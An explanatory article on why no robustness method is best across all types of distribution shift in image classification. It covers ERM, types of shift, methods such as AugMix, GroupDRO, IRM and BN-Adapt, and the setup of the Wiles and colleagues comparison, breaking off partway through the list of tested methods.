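# Why no robustness method is best across all types of distribution shift: what the large comparisons found

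## What is a distribution shift, and what would it mean for one method to be best?

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and that of the data it is later tested or used on. "Distribution" here means how often each combination of input and label occurs. Suppose a laboratory trains a tumour detector on tissue images from a few hospitals, then supplies it to another hospital that stains tissue differently. The detector makes more mistakes there because the images look different, even though the disease is the same. Similar problems arise when people use a wildlife model with new cameras or a driving system in new weather.

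Robustness methods are changes to the data, the training or the model that are intended to raise accuracy under shift. They include adding altered copies of the training images, pretraining on a large general dataset, choosing a different network architecture, and using training rules that draw on data from several known sources. Several of these methods raise accuracy on some shifts, and a few do so on many. But no method in the large comparisons was best on every type of shift, and a method that helped on one type often had no effect or lowered accuracy on another. Most of the evidence for this finding comes from three studies of image classifiers: *The Many Faces of Robustness* by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* by Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) and *OoD-Bench* by Ye, Li and colleagues (2021).

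### Ordinary training and the two kinds of accuracy

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label, such as "tumour". Learning theory treats each input, paired with its correct label, as a random draw from a probability distribution. The training and test sets are samples from the training and test distributions, respectively. The classical theory assumes these two distributions are identical.

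Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, with higher numbers for worse errors, and ERM picks the classifier f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here x_i is the i-th input and y_i its label. In statistics, "risk" means expected loss, and "empirical" means that the average is over the available examples, not the whole distribution. ERM is the usual baseline in comparisons of robustness methods.

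The formula does not include the test distribution. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons why ERM can fall short: the training sample may be too small to represent its own distribution, some of its examples may be noisy or wrongly labelled, and the model may be used on data from a different distribution. Only the last is a distribution shift, so a model can do badly on new data even when the distribution has not changed.

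To separate the causes, researchers measure accuracy twice. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on fresh examples like the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is the share on examples from the shifted distribution. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured both in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. For one dataset, they used ERM to train a tumour classifier on tissue images from several hospitals. The classifier was right on 93.2% of fresh images from those hospitals and on 70.3% of images from a different one.

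Subtracting one figure from the other can mislead, though, because the new data may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields, trained on images from Europe and tested on images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are hard for any model to pick out, so part of a drop in accuracy could be unrelated to the shift. Holding the test distribution fixed and changing the training set avoids this problem. On North American fields, a model whose training data included some North American images scored 63.3%, and a model trained without them scored 49.6%. Both models faced the same kind of field, so the difficulty of the fields cannot explain the 13.7-point gap.

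The term "out-of-distribution" does not specify what has changed. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, it covers any data collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the label identifies a mismatch between training and use but not the mechanism that produced it. Judging whether a method works on every kind of shift therefore requires a list of the kinds.

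### Five types of shift

Three of the types come from Wiles and colleagues, who describe each image by its attributes and let only the frequencies of those attributes change between training and testing. One attribute is the label. Nuisance attributes are those that should not affect the label, such as the hospital that supplied a mammogram.

Suppose a classifier has to identify whether the shape in a picture is a square, an ellipse or a heart, and the shapes can be red, yellow or blue. Shape is the label, and colour is a nuisance attribute. In the test set, every shape appears equally often in every colour, so colour gives no information about shape. The three shifts differ only in what the training set contains.

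In a spurious correlation, a nuisance attribute is correlated with the label in the training data but not in the test data. Suppose all the training squares are red, all the ellipses yellow and all the hearts blue. A classifier that uses only colour can reach the same average training loss as one that recognizes shapes, so the loss is no basis for choosing between them. Both are also right every time on new images with the same pairing of shape and colour. On the test set, where colour is no longer correlated with shape, the colour classifier is right one time in three, no better than guessing. Whether the correlation does harm depends on the task. As Wiles and colleagues point out, a classifier that relied on colour would do well on both sets if the task were to name the colour.

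In a low-data drift, some values of an attribute are rare in training but common in testing. Suppose 1% of the training images show red shapes. A classifier that gets every red shape wrong and everything else right still has an in-distribution accuracy of 99%. On a test set where a third of the shapes are red, its accuracy is 67%. ERM penalizes this failure only slightly because it weights each colour by its frequency in the training set. In practice, the rare values often correspond to groups of people. When Koh and colleagues trained a model to recognize toxic online comments, some demographic groups were a small minority in the training data. The model's accuracy was 92.2% on average but 56.0% on the worst-scoring group.

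In an unseen-attribute shift, some attribute values never occur in training. Wiles and colleagues call it unseen data shift and treat it as the extreme case of low-data drift. If the training set has no blue shapes, what the classifier does with blue shapes has no effect on the training loss. Their definition also requires at least two other colours to occur in training. Red and yellow squares with the same label provide some evidence that colour is irrelevant, while a training set of only red shapes provides none. Moving from several known hospitals to a new one is a shift of this type.

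The first of the remaining two types, rendition shift, is a change from photographs to drawings, paintings, toys and other depictions of the same objects. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives a typical example, in which the training set contains photographs of dogs and the test set contains drawings of them. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs commonly used to train image classifiers, lacks such pictures because its annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Hendrycks and colleagues therefore collected 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including embroidery, origami, tattoos, sculptures and plush toys. People have little difficulty recognising a lighthouse in a cartoon, but image classifiers rely heavily on texture, and the textures in a cartoon are quite unlike those in a photograph.

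In a corruption shift, noise, blur, weather effects or compression degrade the images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) simulated fifteen such degradations at five strengths each. They include grain from poor light, blur from a moving camera, frost on a lens, fog and JPEG artefacts. Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy on images degraded in such ways. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, is its accuracy under the worst small change that someone could craft against that particular classifier.

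These types overlap. A drawing has an unseen value of an attribute that could be called manner of depiction, and a foggy picture has an unseen value of image quality. But a training set of only clear photographs has a single value of each attribute, so it does not meet the condition that Wiles and colleagues set for unseen-attribute shifts. Without images that differ in depiction or fog, a classifier cannot learn from the training set that these differences do not matter. It probably has to learn this from other data, such as altered copies of the images or a second dataset. Real data also combine types. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) mention photographs from wildlife cameras, where the test set has new camera locations and some species have far fewer images than others.

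### Three meanings of "best"

Someone who calls a robustness method the best may be making any of three claims:

- *Better on average*: over some set of shifts, the method's mean accuracy is higher than ERM's.
- *Never worse*: there is no shift on which the method's accuracy is below ERM's.
- *First everywhere*: on every shift, the method's accuracy is at least as high as that of any other method in the comparison.

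An invented example shows how they come apart. The figures are out-of-distribution accuracies in per cent.

| | Spurious correlation | Low-data drift | Corruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Method A | 52 | 70 | 73 | 65 |
| Method B | 70 | 62 | 66 | 66 |

Both methods do better than ERM on average, and Method A is never worse than ERM. Method B has the highest average but does worse than ERM on corruptions. Neither method is best on all three shifts, because B is best on spurious correlation and A is best on the other two.

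A method that ranks first on every shift is never worse than ERM, since ERM is one of the competitors, and a method that is never worse than ERM cannot have a lower average. The reverse does not hold, because a method can match or beat ERM's average and still be worse on some shifts, and a method that is never worse than ERM may still lose to other methods. Averages also depend on which shifts a benchmark includes. Without the spurious-correlation column, method B, which had looked like the overall winner, averages 64 to ERM's 65.

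Which claim matters depends on what the user knows about the coming shift. Someone who is sure that the only problem will be motion blur needs the method that does best on blur and can ignore results on other shifts. Someone who doesn't know what shift to expect has good reason to care about the "never worse" claim, and would like the "first everywhere" claim to hold for some method, since that would make the choice trivial.

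Most of the large comparisons bear on two senses of "best", being never worse and being first everywhere. Wiles and colleagues looked for a method that is first everywhere and did not find one, but they report that some methods improve on ERM. In 2026, Hanselle and colleagues similarly found that no single method dominated on corrupted images and a language task, and that the preferred method changed with the task and the measure of success.

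Hendrycks and colleagues and Ye and colleagues asked whether any method improves on the baseline on every shift, which is a slightly stricter standard than never doing worse. No method that Hendrycks and colleagues tested met it, although many helped on several shifts. Ye and colleagues sorted datasets into two groups by their dominant kind of shift, and most of the algorithms they tested beat ERM on at most one group. A method can fail this standard by leaving accuracy unchanged on some shift, so failing it does not prove that the method ever does worse than the baseline. However, both studies also recorded cases in which a method did do worse.

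Some methods do help. The discouraging results on average performance concern one family, domain-generalization algorithms, which train on data from several known domains (such as hospitals or styles of picture) in the hope of coping with a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that these algorithms had no clear advantage over carefully implemented ERM, and Koh and colleagues found much the same on most of their datasets. Wiles and colleagues found large gains in many cases from pretraining and from augmentation, which adds altered training images. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that robust algorithms beat standard ones on average, even though the shift an algorithm was meant to handle did not reliably predict where it did well.

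A large study by Jeon and colleagues seems to support the opposite view. They report that a model that improves on one type of shift tends to improve on others too. If that is right, it is evidence that a method can come close to never being worse. It does not establish that one method is best on every shift, because several methods could each improve results across shifts while a different one ranks first on each.

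## How do the compared methods try to produce robustness?

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) trains a network to minimize its average loss on a training set, and each robustness method changes the network, the loss or the training set, or more than one of these. Augmentation adds altered images to the training set. Reweighting changes how much each image counts toward the average loss. Most domain-generalization algorithms add a penalty to the loss, and pretraining changes the network's starting weights. One method adjusts the network's batch-normalization statistics after training instead.

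Many of these changes make sense if, as Wiles and colleagues assume, a shift alters only how often the attributes occur. Their model first draws a label y and a nuisance attribute a with probability p(y, a), then draws an image x with that label and attribute with probability p(x | y, a). A shift changes only p(y, a), so red squares may be rarer in training than in testing, but they look the same in both. Under this assumption, a method can sample existing images more or less often until the attributes have the right frequencies, create images for the missing combinations, or train the network to compute features that do not depend on a.

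### Augmentation: adding altered images

Data augmentation trains the classifier on altered copies of images, each with the label of the original. A classifier that has to give the same label to a square and a rotated copy of it cannot rely on orientation. The simplest version in the comparisons, ImageNet augmentation, uses random crops and colour changes. All augmentation assumes that the label is still correct after the alteration, but this depends on the data. A mirror image of a cat still shows a cat, but a mirror image of a handwritten digit may no longer be a valid digit.

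Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, used a search algorithm to choose how to alter training images, starting from sixteen simple operations such as shearing, rotating and inverting the colours. A sub-policy is a sequence of two operations, each with its own probability and strength. For example, one sub-policy applies a horizontal shear of strength 7 out of 10 with probability 0.9, then inverts the colours with probability 0.8. A policy contains five sub-policies, and training applies one of them, chosen at random, to each image. During the search, a controller network generates a policy, a small classifier trains on images altered by that policy, and the classifier's accuracy on validation images is the controller's reward. After about 15,000 policies, Cubuk and colleagues merged the five best into one. The search took an estimated 5,000 GPU hours on CIFAR-10, a dataset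 of small photographs. Because the validation images come from the same dataset as the training images, the search optimizes in-distribution accuracy, and any gain under shift is a by-product.

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) dropped the search for a learned policy. Earlier work had suggested that learned policies help mainly by making the training images more varied, which random choices can also do. For each image, RandAugment draws N operations from a list of fourteen, all equally likely, and applies them in turn at a shared strength M. Only N and M need to be set, so trying a handful of combinations is enough.

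Long chains of operations can degrade an image until nobody could recognize it. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, avoided this by blending several short chains with the original image:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

Here x is the original image, and each c_i is a random chain of one to three operations. The weights w_i are random and sum to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original remains. AugMix also adds a consistency term to the loss. For each image, the network makes predictions for the original and for two altered versions, and the loss is

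$$\ell(p, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar{p}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,\bar{p}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,\bar{p})\Big]$$

where p, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted class probabilities for the three images and p̄ is their average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The number λ sets the weight of the term, which is small when the network gives similar predictions for all three images.

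AugMix was designed for unforeseen corruptions, so its designers excluded every operation that overlaps with Hendrycks and Dietterich's fifteen test corruptions, including contrast and brightness changes, and added no noise or blur. Wiles and colleagues tested AugMix with the blended images but without the consistency term, so their results don't cover the full method.

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, distorts images by passing them through an image-to-image network, such as one that compresses and reconstructs pictures or one that sharpens them. While a clean image passes through, DeepAugment randomly damages the network by setting some weights or intermediate signals to zero, flipping their signs, or transposing them. The output still shows the same object, but with odd textures and colours that no simple operation would produce.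 Hendrycks and colleagues used two such networks to make two distorted copies of the training set, then trained on these together with the clean images.

None of these methods uses information about the nuisance attribute. Learned augmentation does. It relies on a generative model that rewrites one attribute of an image, such as its colour, and leaves the rest alone. Wiles and colleagues call their version CycleGAN, after a well-known image-translation network, although they used a relative called StarGAN because their attributes had more than two values. They trained the generator to minimize

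$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{class}} - \lambda_3 L_{\text{adv}}$$

The reconstruction loss L_rec is high if changing an image's colour and then changing it back does not restore the original image. The classifier loss L_class is high if a separate classifier does not detect the requested colour in the new image. The adversarial loss L_adv belongs to a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. L_adv has a minus sign because the generator improves when that network fails. The three λs are weights.

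Wiles and colleagues then used the generator to rewrite each training image to match a randomly picked attribute value, with every value equally likely, and kept the label. They trained the classifier on the rewritten images only. Even if nearly all the original squares are red, the rewritten squares come in every colour, so colour no longer predicts shape. The method depends on how well the generator works. If it also rounds off the corners when it changes the colour, some images end up with the wrong label, and if it was trained without any blue shapes, it had no examples to learn blue from.

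### Reweighting: making some examples count more

Weighted resampling keeps the images as they are and changes how often training draws them. In ordinary training, each of the n examples has the same probability, 1/n, of being drawn. With weighted resampling, example i has probability

$$P(i) = \frac{W(y_i, a_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} W(y_j, a_j)}, \qquad W(y, a) = \frac{p(y, a)}{p_{\text{train}}(y, a)}$$

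where p_train(y, a) is the share of training examples with label y and attribute a, and p(y, a) is the share that the user wants. The right shares are usually unknown, so a common choice is to make every combination equally frequent.

Suppose that 1% of the training shapes are red, 49.5% are yellow and 49.5% are blue, with squares, ellipses and hearts equally common in each colour. The target is a third for each colour. A red image then has a weight of 33.3 and any other image a weight of 0.67, so training draws each red image about fifty times as often as any other image. This repeats the same few red images without adding new ones. If a combination is missing from the training set, p_train is zero, the weight is undefined, and there is no image to draw. Wiles and colleagues describe resampling as part of their standard setup, so their baseline is not quite plain ERM.

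Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted an older idea, group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), to large neural networks. They divided the training set into groups, one for each combination of label and nuisance attribute, and minimized the loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

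Here g_i is the group of example i, and n_g is the number of examples in group g. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. These images hardly affect the average loss over the whole set, but if their average loss is the highest of the four groups, GroupDRO's objective depends on them alone.

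GroupDRO minimizes the loss on the worst training group. The average loss on any mixture of the groups can be no higher than the loss on the worst one, so keeping that loss low protects against every mixture. GroupDRO assumes that the test data are a mixture of the training groups and offers no protection against a new group.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, and the weights sum to 1. At each step, it draws an example from some group, raises that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss on the example, and rescales all the weights. It then scales the network update by that group's weight. Groups with persistently high losses therefore gain influence. Weighted resampling instead uses fixed weights that depend only on how common each group is.

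A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups. Minimizing the maximum loss is then no different from minimizing the average. Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognize blond hair and few of the men were blond. With standard settings, GroupDRO reached 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group. Penalizing large network weights much more strongly, which prevented a perfect fit, raised this to 86.7%.

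GroupDRO needs a group label for every training example, which can be expensive. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) replaced these labels with the mistakes of an ordinary classifier. Their method, JTT, trains a classifier with ERM for a limited number of steps, then trains a new one on the same data with the misclassified examples repeated several times. The assumption is that a briefly trained network learns the easy spurious cue, such as the background, first. Its mistakes would then be mostly images that break the correlation, such as waterbirds on land.

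JTT still requires group labels on a small validation set, because Liu and colleagues use accuracy on the worst group to choose the length of the first training run and the number of copies. Wiles and colleagues instead fixed the number of copies at twenty and the first run at half the usual length, and selected models by overall validation accuracy. They therefore tested JTT without the group labels that Liu and colleagues found essential for tuning.

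### Invariance: penalizing differences between domains

The next four methods are domain-generalization algorithms. They assume that whatever stays the same across the training domains will probably stay the same in a new one, but they differ in what they require to stay the same. The classifier f consists of a feature extractor φ, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final layer c, which turns those numbers into a label, so f(x) = c(φ(x)). R_e(f) is the average loss in domain e, for domains 1 to m. Wiles and colleagues treat each value of the nuisance attribute as a domain.

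**DANN.** Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trained a network whose features do not reveal the domain of an image. A second classifier h predicts the domain from the features, and the feature extractor learns to make it fail:

$$\min_{\varphi,\, c}\; \max_{h}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(c(\varphi(x_i)), y_i\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(\varphi(x_i)), e_i\big)$$

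Here e_i is the domain of example i, and λ sets how much hiding the domain matters relative to predicting the label. The domain classifier h maximizes the expression by minimizing its own loss, which has a minus sign. The feature extractor φ minimizes the expression by keeping the label loss low and the domain loss high. Ganin and colleagues implemented this with a gradient reversal layer between φ and h. The layer passes features to h unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient that comes back, so φ learns to make the domain harder for h to recognize.

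DANN was designed for a somewhat different problem, in which unlabelled images from the test domain are available during training. Its theoretical basis there is a bound on the test-domain error. Apart from terms that shrink as the sample grows, this error is at most the sum of the training-domain error, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both domains. DANN reduces the first two quantities but does not control the third. The comparisons of robustness methods provide no test-domain images, so the domain classifier h can only learn to distinguish the training domains from one another, and the bound does not directly apply to a new domain.

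**CORAL.** CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares summary statistics of the features and needs no second classifier. In the version that Wiles and colleagues describe, the loss is, up to constant factors,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{e < e'} \Big( \lVert \mu_e - \mu_{e'} \rVert^2 + \lVert C_e - C_{e'} \rVert_F^2 \Big)$$

where μ_e is the mean feature vector in domain e, and C_e is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. The sum covers every pair of domains, and the double bars denote the sum of squared differences between entries. The original version had no term for the means and matched only the covariances. Two domains can have the same means and covariances and still differ in other respects, so this condition is weaker than DANN's.

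Both DANN and CORAL assume that each label makes up about the same share of every domain. If most tumour images came from one hospital, any feature that helped detect tumours would also help identify the hospital, and the penalty would work against accuracy.

**IRM.** Invariant risk minimization (IRM) allows the features to differ between domains. What has to stay the same is the relation between features and label, so that one final layer is the best possible in every domain. Checking this exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each domain, so the practical version uses a penalty:

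$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\Big[ R_e(f) + \lambda \,\big( \nabla_{w} R_e(w \cdot f)\big|_{w=1} \big)^2 \Big]$$

Here f gives the network's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities, and w is a single number that multiplies them all. A larger w makes every prediction more confident. The symbol ∇_w denotes the rate at which the loss changes with w, measured at w = 1. If this rate is zero in a domain, a small change in confidence would not lower the loss there. Otherwise, the final layer is not the best one for that domain, and the penalty is positive.

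An invented example, modelled on a dataset of coloured digits that Ye and colleagues use, shows what the penalty does. It has two labels, two colours and two training domains of equal size. The colour matches the label for 90% of the images in the first domain and 80% in the second. The shape matches it for 75% in both. A classifier that uses only colour has its lowest average loss on the pooled data, 0.42, when it is always 85% confident. A shape classifier with 75% confidence has an average loss of 0.56, so ERM selects the colour classifier. But 85% confidence is too low for the first domain and too high for the second. The rates of change are −0.087 and +0.087, and their average square is 0.0075. For the shape classifier, both rates are zero. Of these two classifiers, IRM therefore selects the shape classifier when λ exceeds about 19. In a new domain where colour matches the label for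 only 10% of the images, the shape classifier would still be right 75% of the time and the colour classifier 10%.

The two training domains must differ in how often colour matches the label. If colour had matched it equally often in both, the penalty would have been zero for colour too.

**VREx.** Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) penalizes differences between the domains' losses:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f) \;+\; \beta \,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big)$$

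Var is the variance of the losses, and β is the weight of the penalty. In the example, the colour classifier has losses of 0.34 and 0.51, and the shape classifier has 0.56 in both domains, so a large enough β again favours shape. VREx penalises variance because a loss that rises from one training domain to the next may rise further in a new domain. GroupDRO also compares losses between parts of the training data, but it guards only against new mixtures of those parts. VREx is meant for test domains that differ more from the training domains than the training domains differ from each other. It assumes that the losses can be made equal without raising them too much. If the images from one hospital are blurrier, the variance can also fall because the classifier gets worse on the sharp ones.

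The comparisons also include Domain MixUp and SagNet. Domain MixUp blends images from different domains and trains the network to blend its predictions in the same proportion. Like DANN, SagNet uses an adversary, but uses it to remove information about an image's style.

### Pretraining, architecture and batch normalization

A pretrained network starts the task with weights learned from a large general dataset. The assumption is that the network has already learned to ignore changes of scale, position or colour, and that these changes are also irrelevant to the new task. Unlike the invariance algorithms, pretraining needs no attribute or domain labels.

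Pretraining involves different amounts of data in different studies. Wiles and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted the whole network to small datasets of shapes, toys, tissue or wildlife. In most of Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, ImageNet was the task itself, so they needed larger datasets for pretraining. They used one with about 14 million labelled images, roughly ten times as many as in ImageNet, and a network that others had pretrained on about a billion Instagram images with hashtags for labels. The pretraining results from the two studies are therefore for different interventions. Wiles and colleagues also tested a related method, the β-VAE, which learns without labels to describe each image by a few separate factors.

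Choosing another architecture changes which features a network learns easily, but the choice is not tailored to a particular shift. A convolutional network, such as ResNet, scans the whole image with the same small filters, so an object produces similar signals wherever it appears. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention to relate each patch to all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues tested self-attention separately by adding it to convolutional networks, on the theory that it helps a model connect distant parts of an image. Architectures also differ in size, and the networks that Wiles and colleagues compared ranged from 3 million to 86 million adjustable weights.

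BN-Adapt changes a network after training. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalization layers, which subtract from each feature its mean and divide by its standard deviation. During training, the network computes both from the current batch of images, and it stores running averages for later use. If the test images are foggy, the stored values no longer fit, and every later layer receives inputs in an unfamiliar range. BN-Adapt replaces the stored mean with a compromise:

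$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{r\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \mu_{\text{test}}}{r + 1}$$

Here μ_train is the stored mean, μ_test is the mean over a set of test images, and r sets how much weight the stored value gets. The method combines the variances (squared standard deviations) in the same way. It needs no labels, but it does need batches of test images before the network classifies them. It assumes that the shift moves and stretches the features without changing their relation to the label, which is plausible for fog or a contrast change. Wiles and colleagues used r = 10, which gives the new images a weight of 1/11, and adjusted separately for each value of the nuisance attribute.

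### The methods side by side

The last column of the table gives the shift each method was built for, which may not be the one it handles best. Researchers also classify some methods differently. Sagawa and colleagues present GroupDRO as a remedy for spurious correlations, while Jeon and colleagues list it under low-data drift. Both descriptions fit, because waterbirds on land are rare and are exceptions to the correlation between bird and background. Jeon and colleagues list IRM under all three controlled shifts.

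| Method | Mechanism | Extra information needed | Designed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | Sequences of image operations found by search | None | In-distribution accuracy |
| RandAugment | Random operations at one shared strength | None | In-distribution accuracy |
| AugMix | Blends of short chains, plus a consistency term | None | Corruption shift |
| DeepAugment | Distortion by a damaged image network | An image-to-image network | Real-world shifts in general |
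| CycleGAN | Rewriting one attribute of each image | Attribute labels | Weak accuracy on subgroups |
| Weighted resampling | Drawing rare combinations more often | Attribute labels, target frequencies | Known changes in frequency |
| GroupDRO | Minimizing the worst group's loss | Group labels | Spurious correlation |
| JTT | Repeating examples that a first model gets wrong | Group labels for validation only | Spurious correlation |
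| DANN | Features that hide the domain | Domain labels | A known new domain |
| CORAL | Equal feature means and covariances | Domain labels | A known new domain |
| IRM | One final layer that is best in all domains | Domain labels | Spurious correlation that varies by domain |
| VREx | Equal losses in all domains | Domain labels | Larger shifts of the kind seen in training |
| Pretraining | Starting from general features | A large general dataset | No particular shift |
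| Architecture and size | Different or more features | None | No particular shift |
| BN-Adapt | Updated normalization statistics | Unlabelled test images | Corruption shift |

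## What happened when 19 methods were tested on three controlled shifts?

Wiles and colleagues at DeepMind tested 19 methods on spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen-attribute shift, training more than 85,000 models on six image datasets. No method was best on all three shifts. CycleGAN, the learned augmentation, did best under spurious correlation, and pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift. Under unseen-attribute shift, pretraining and ImageNet augmentation had the best overall ranks, but pretraining was not the best on either of the two real-world datasets. Several methods gave large gains over ERM.

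Most benchmarks offer one shift per dataset. If a method helps on tissue images from a new hospital but fails on photographs from a new wildlife camera, the cause could be the type of shift, the task or the images. Wiles and colleagues built all three shifts from each dataset, so they could change the shift while keeping the same kind of image and, with few exceptions, the same task.

### Three shifts from one assumption

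The framework assumes that hidden factors z, such as an object's shape, colour, position and angle, determine what an image x looks like. The label y and the nuisance attribute a depend on the same factors, and once z is known they give no further information about the image. The joint probability is then

$$p(x, y, a) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(y, a \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz = p(y, a) \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z \mid y, a)\, dz = p(y, a)\, p(x \mid y, a)$$

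The second step uses Bayes' rule to rewrite p(y, a | z) p(z) as p(y, a) p(z | y, a). The same factorization works for any number of attributes.

The assumption that a shift changes only p(y, a) has a useful consequence for accuracy. Let A(y, a) be a trained classifier's accuracy on fresh images with label y and attribute a. Those images look the same before and after the shift, so A(y, a) stays the same too, and the overall accuracy is

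$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{y,\,a} p(y, a)\, A(y, a)$$

Only the weights in this average can change, so if accuracy falls, the classifier must be less accurate on the combinations that became more common than on those that became rarer. For example, the colour classifier described earlier is right on three of the nine combinations of shape and colour. Those three make up all of its training data but only a third of the test set.

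The attribute distribution splits further into p(a), the frequency of each attribute value, and p(y | a), the frequency of each label given that value. Low-data drift and unseen-attribute shift change p(a), and spurious correlation changes p(y | a). The table shows this for dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes where the label is the shape and the nuisance attribute is the colour.

| | p(red), p(green), p(blue) | p(shape given colour) |
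|---|---|---|
| Test set | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 for every shape |
| Training, spurious correlation | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Almost 1 for one shape, almost 0 for the others |
| Training, low-data drift | Almost 1/2, almost 1/2, almost 0 | 1/3 for every shape |
| Training, unseen-attribute shift | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3 for every shape |

Any change in the joint distribution of two attributes is a change in p(a), in p(y | a) or in both. Wiles and colleagues therefore call the three shifts the building blocks of more complex ones. But this describes only the distributions, and does not guarantee that a method that works on each shift separately will also work when they are combined.

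The assumption that p(x | y, a) stays fixed also excludes some real shifts. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its images change while the attribute "hospital" keeps the same value. The framework can describe this change only if the scanner is one of the attributes.

### Six datasets and the number N

For each dataset, Wiles and colleagues picked one attribute as the label and another as the nuisance attribute.

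| Dataset | Images | Label | Nuisance attribute | Values made rare or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Drawn shapes | Shape (3) | Colour (3) | 1 of 3 |
| MPI3D | Photographs of objects on a robotic arm | Shape (6) | Object colour (6) | 4 of 6 |
| Shapes3D | Rendered shapes in a room | Shape (4) | Object colour (10) | 8 of 10 |
| SmallNORB | Photographs of toys | Category (5) | Horizontal viewing angle (18) | 14 of 18 |
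| Camelyon17 | Tissue from several hospitals | Tumour or not (2) | Hospital (5) | 2 of 5 |
| iWildCam | Photographs from wildlife cameras | Animal (186) | Camera location (324) | 79 of 324 |

The first four are simple laboratory datasets. Only Camelyon17 and iWildCam contain data from practical use, and both come from *WILDS*, the collection by Koh and colleagues. For the spurious correlation on SmallNORB, the nuisance attribute was lighting, not viewing angle.

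To create a spurious correlation, the researchers took all the images that fit a fixed pairing of label and attribute, then added N images from the uncorrelated distribution. N had to be at least 1 because, with no exceptions to the pairing, the training set would not show whether the task was to name, for example, the shape or the colour. In the Camelyon17 pairing, three hospitals supplied images of only one class and the other two only the other class. On iWildCam, the researchers paired each animal with the location where it appears most often.

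For low-data drift, the training set contained all images with the common attribute values and only N images with the rare ones. In unseen-attribute shift, N = 0. A larger N means a milder shift, and a plot of accuracy against N shows whether a method helps only when the training set already has many of the rare images.

The paper's appendix defines N but does not list every value. The released code, Google DeepMind's *Distribution Shift Framework* (2022), covers dSprites, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, and by default it runs through nine values of N: 1, 5, 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000. It also draws half of all training images from the N exceptional ones. With N = 10, each of those ten images makes up 5% of the images the network trains on. A full run of 100,000 steps with 128 images per step would repeat each of them about 640,000 times. The baseline already includes this weighted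 resampling, described earlier, so a robustness method could improve on it only by adding something that repetition could not provide.

Wiles and colleagues intended the test set to contain every combination of attributes equally often, but this isn't exactly possible on iWildCam because many animals never appear at many of the locations. For unseen-attribute shift on the two real-world datasets, they used the existing *WILDS* split, which has separate test hospitals and locations.

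The shifts also differed in severity. Suppose a classifier is always right on attribute values it has seen and guesses at random on the rest. It would score 78% on dSprites, where one colour in three is missing, and 40% on Shapes3D, where eight in ten are missing. A robustness method could therefore improve its score by at most 22 points on dSprites and 60 on Shapes3D.

### Training and choosing the models

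The 19 methods fall into six groups:

- five architectures: ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNet101, a ViT and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network with no built-in knowledge of how pixels are arranged
- four heuristic augmentations: ImageNet augmentation, AugMix, RandAugment and AutoAugment
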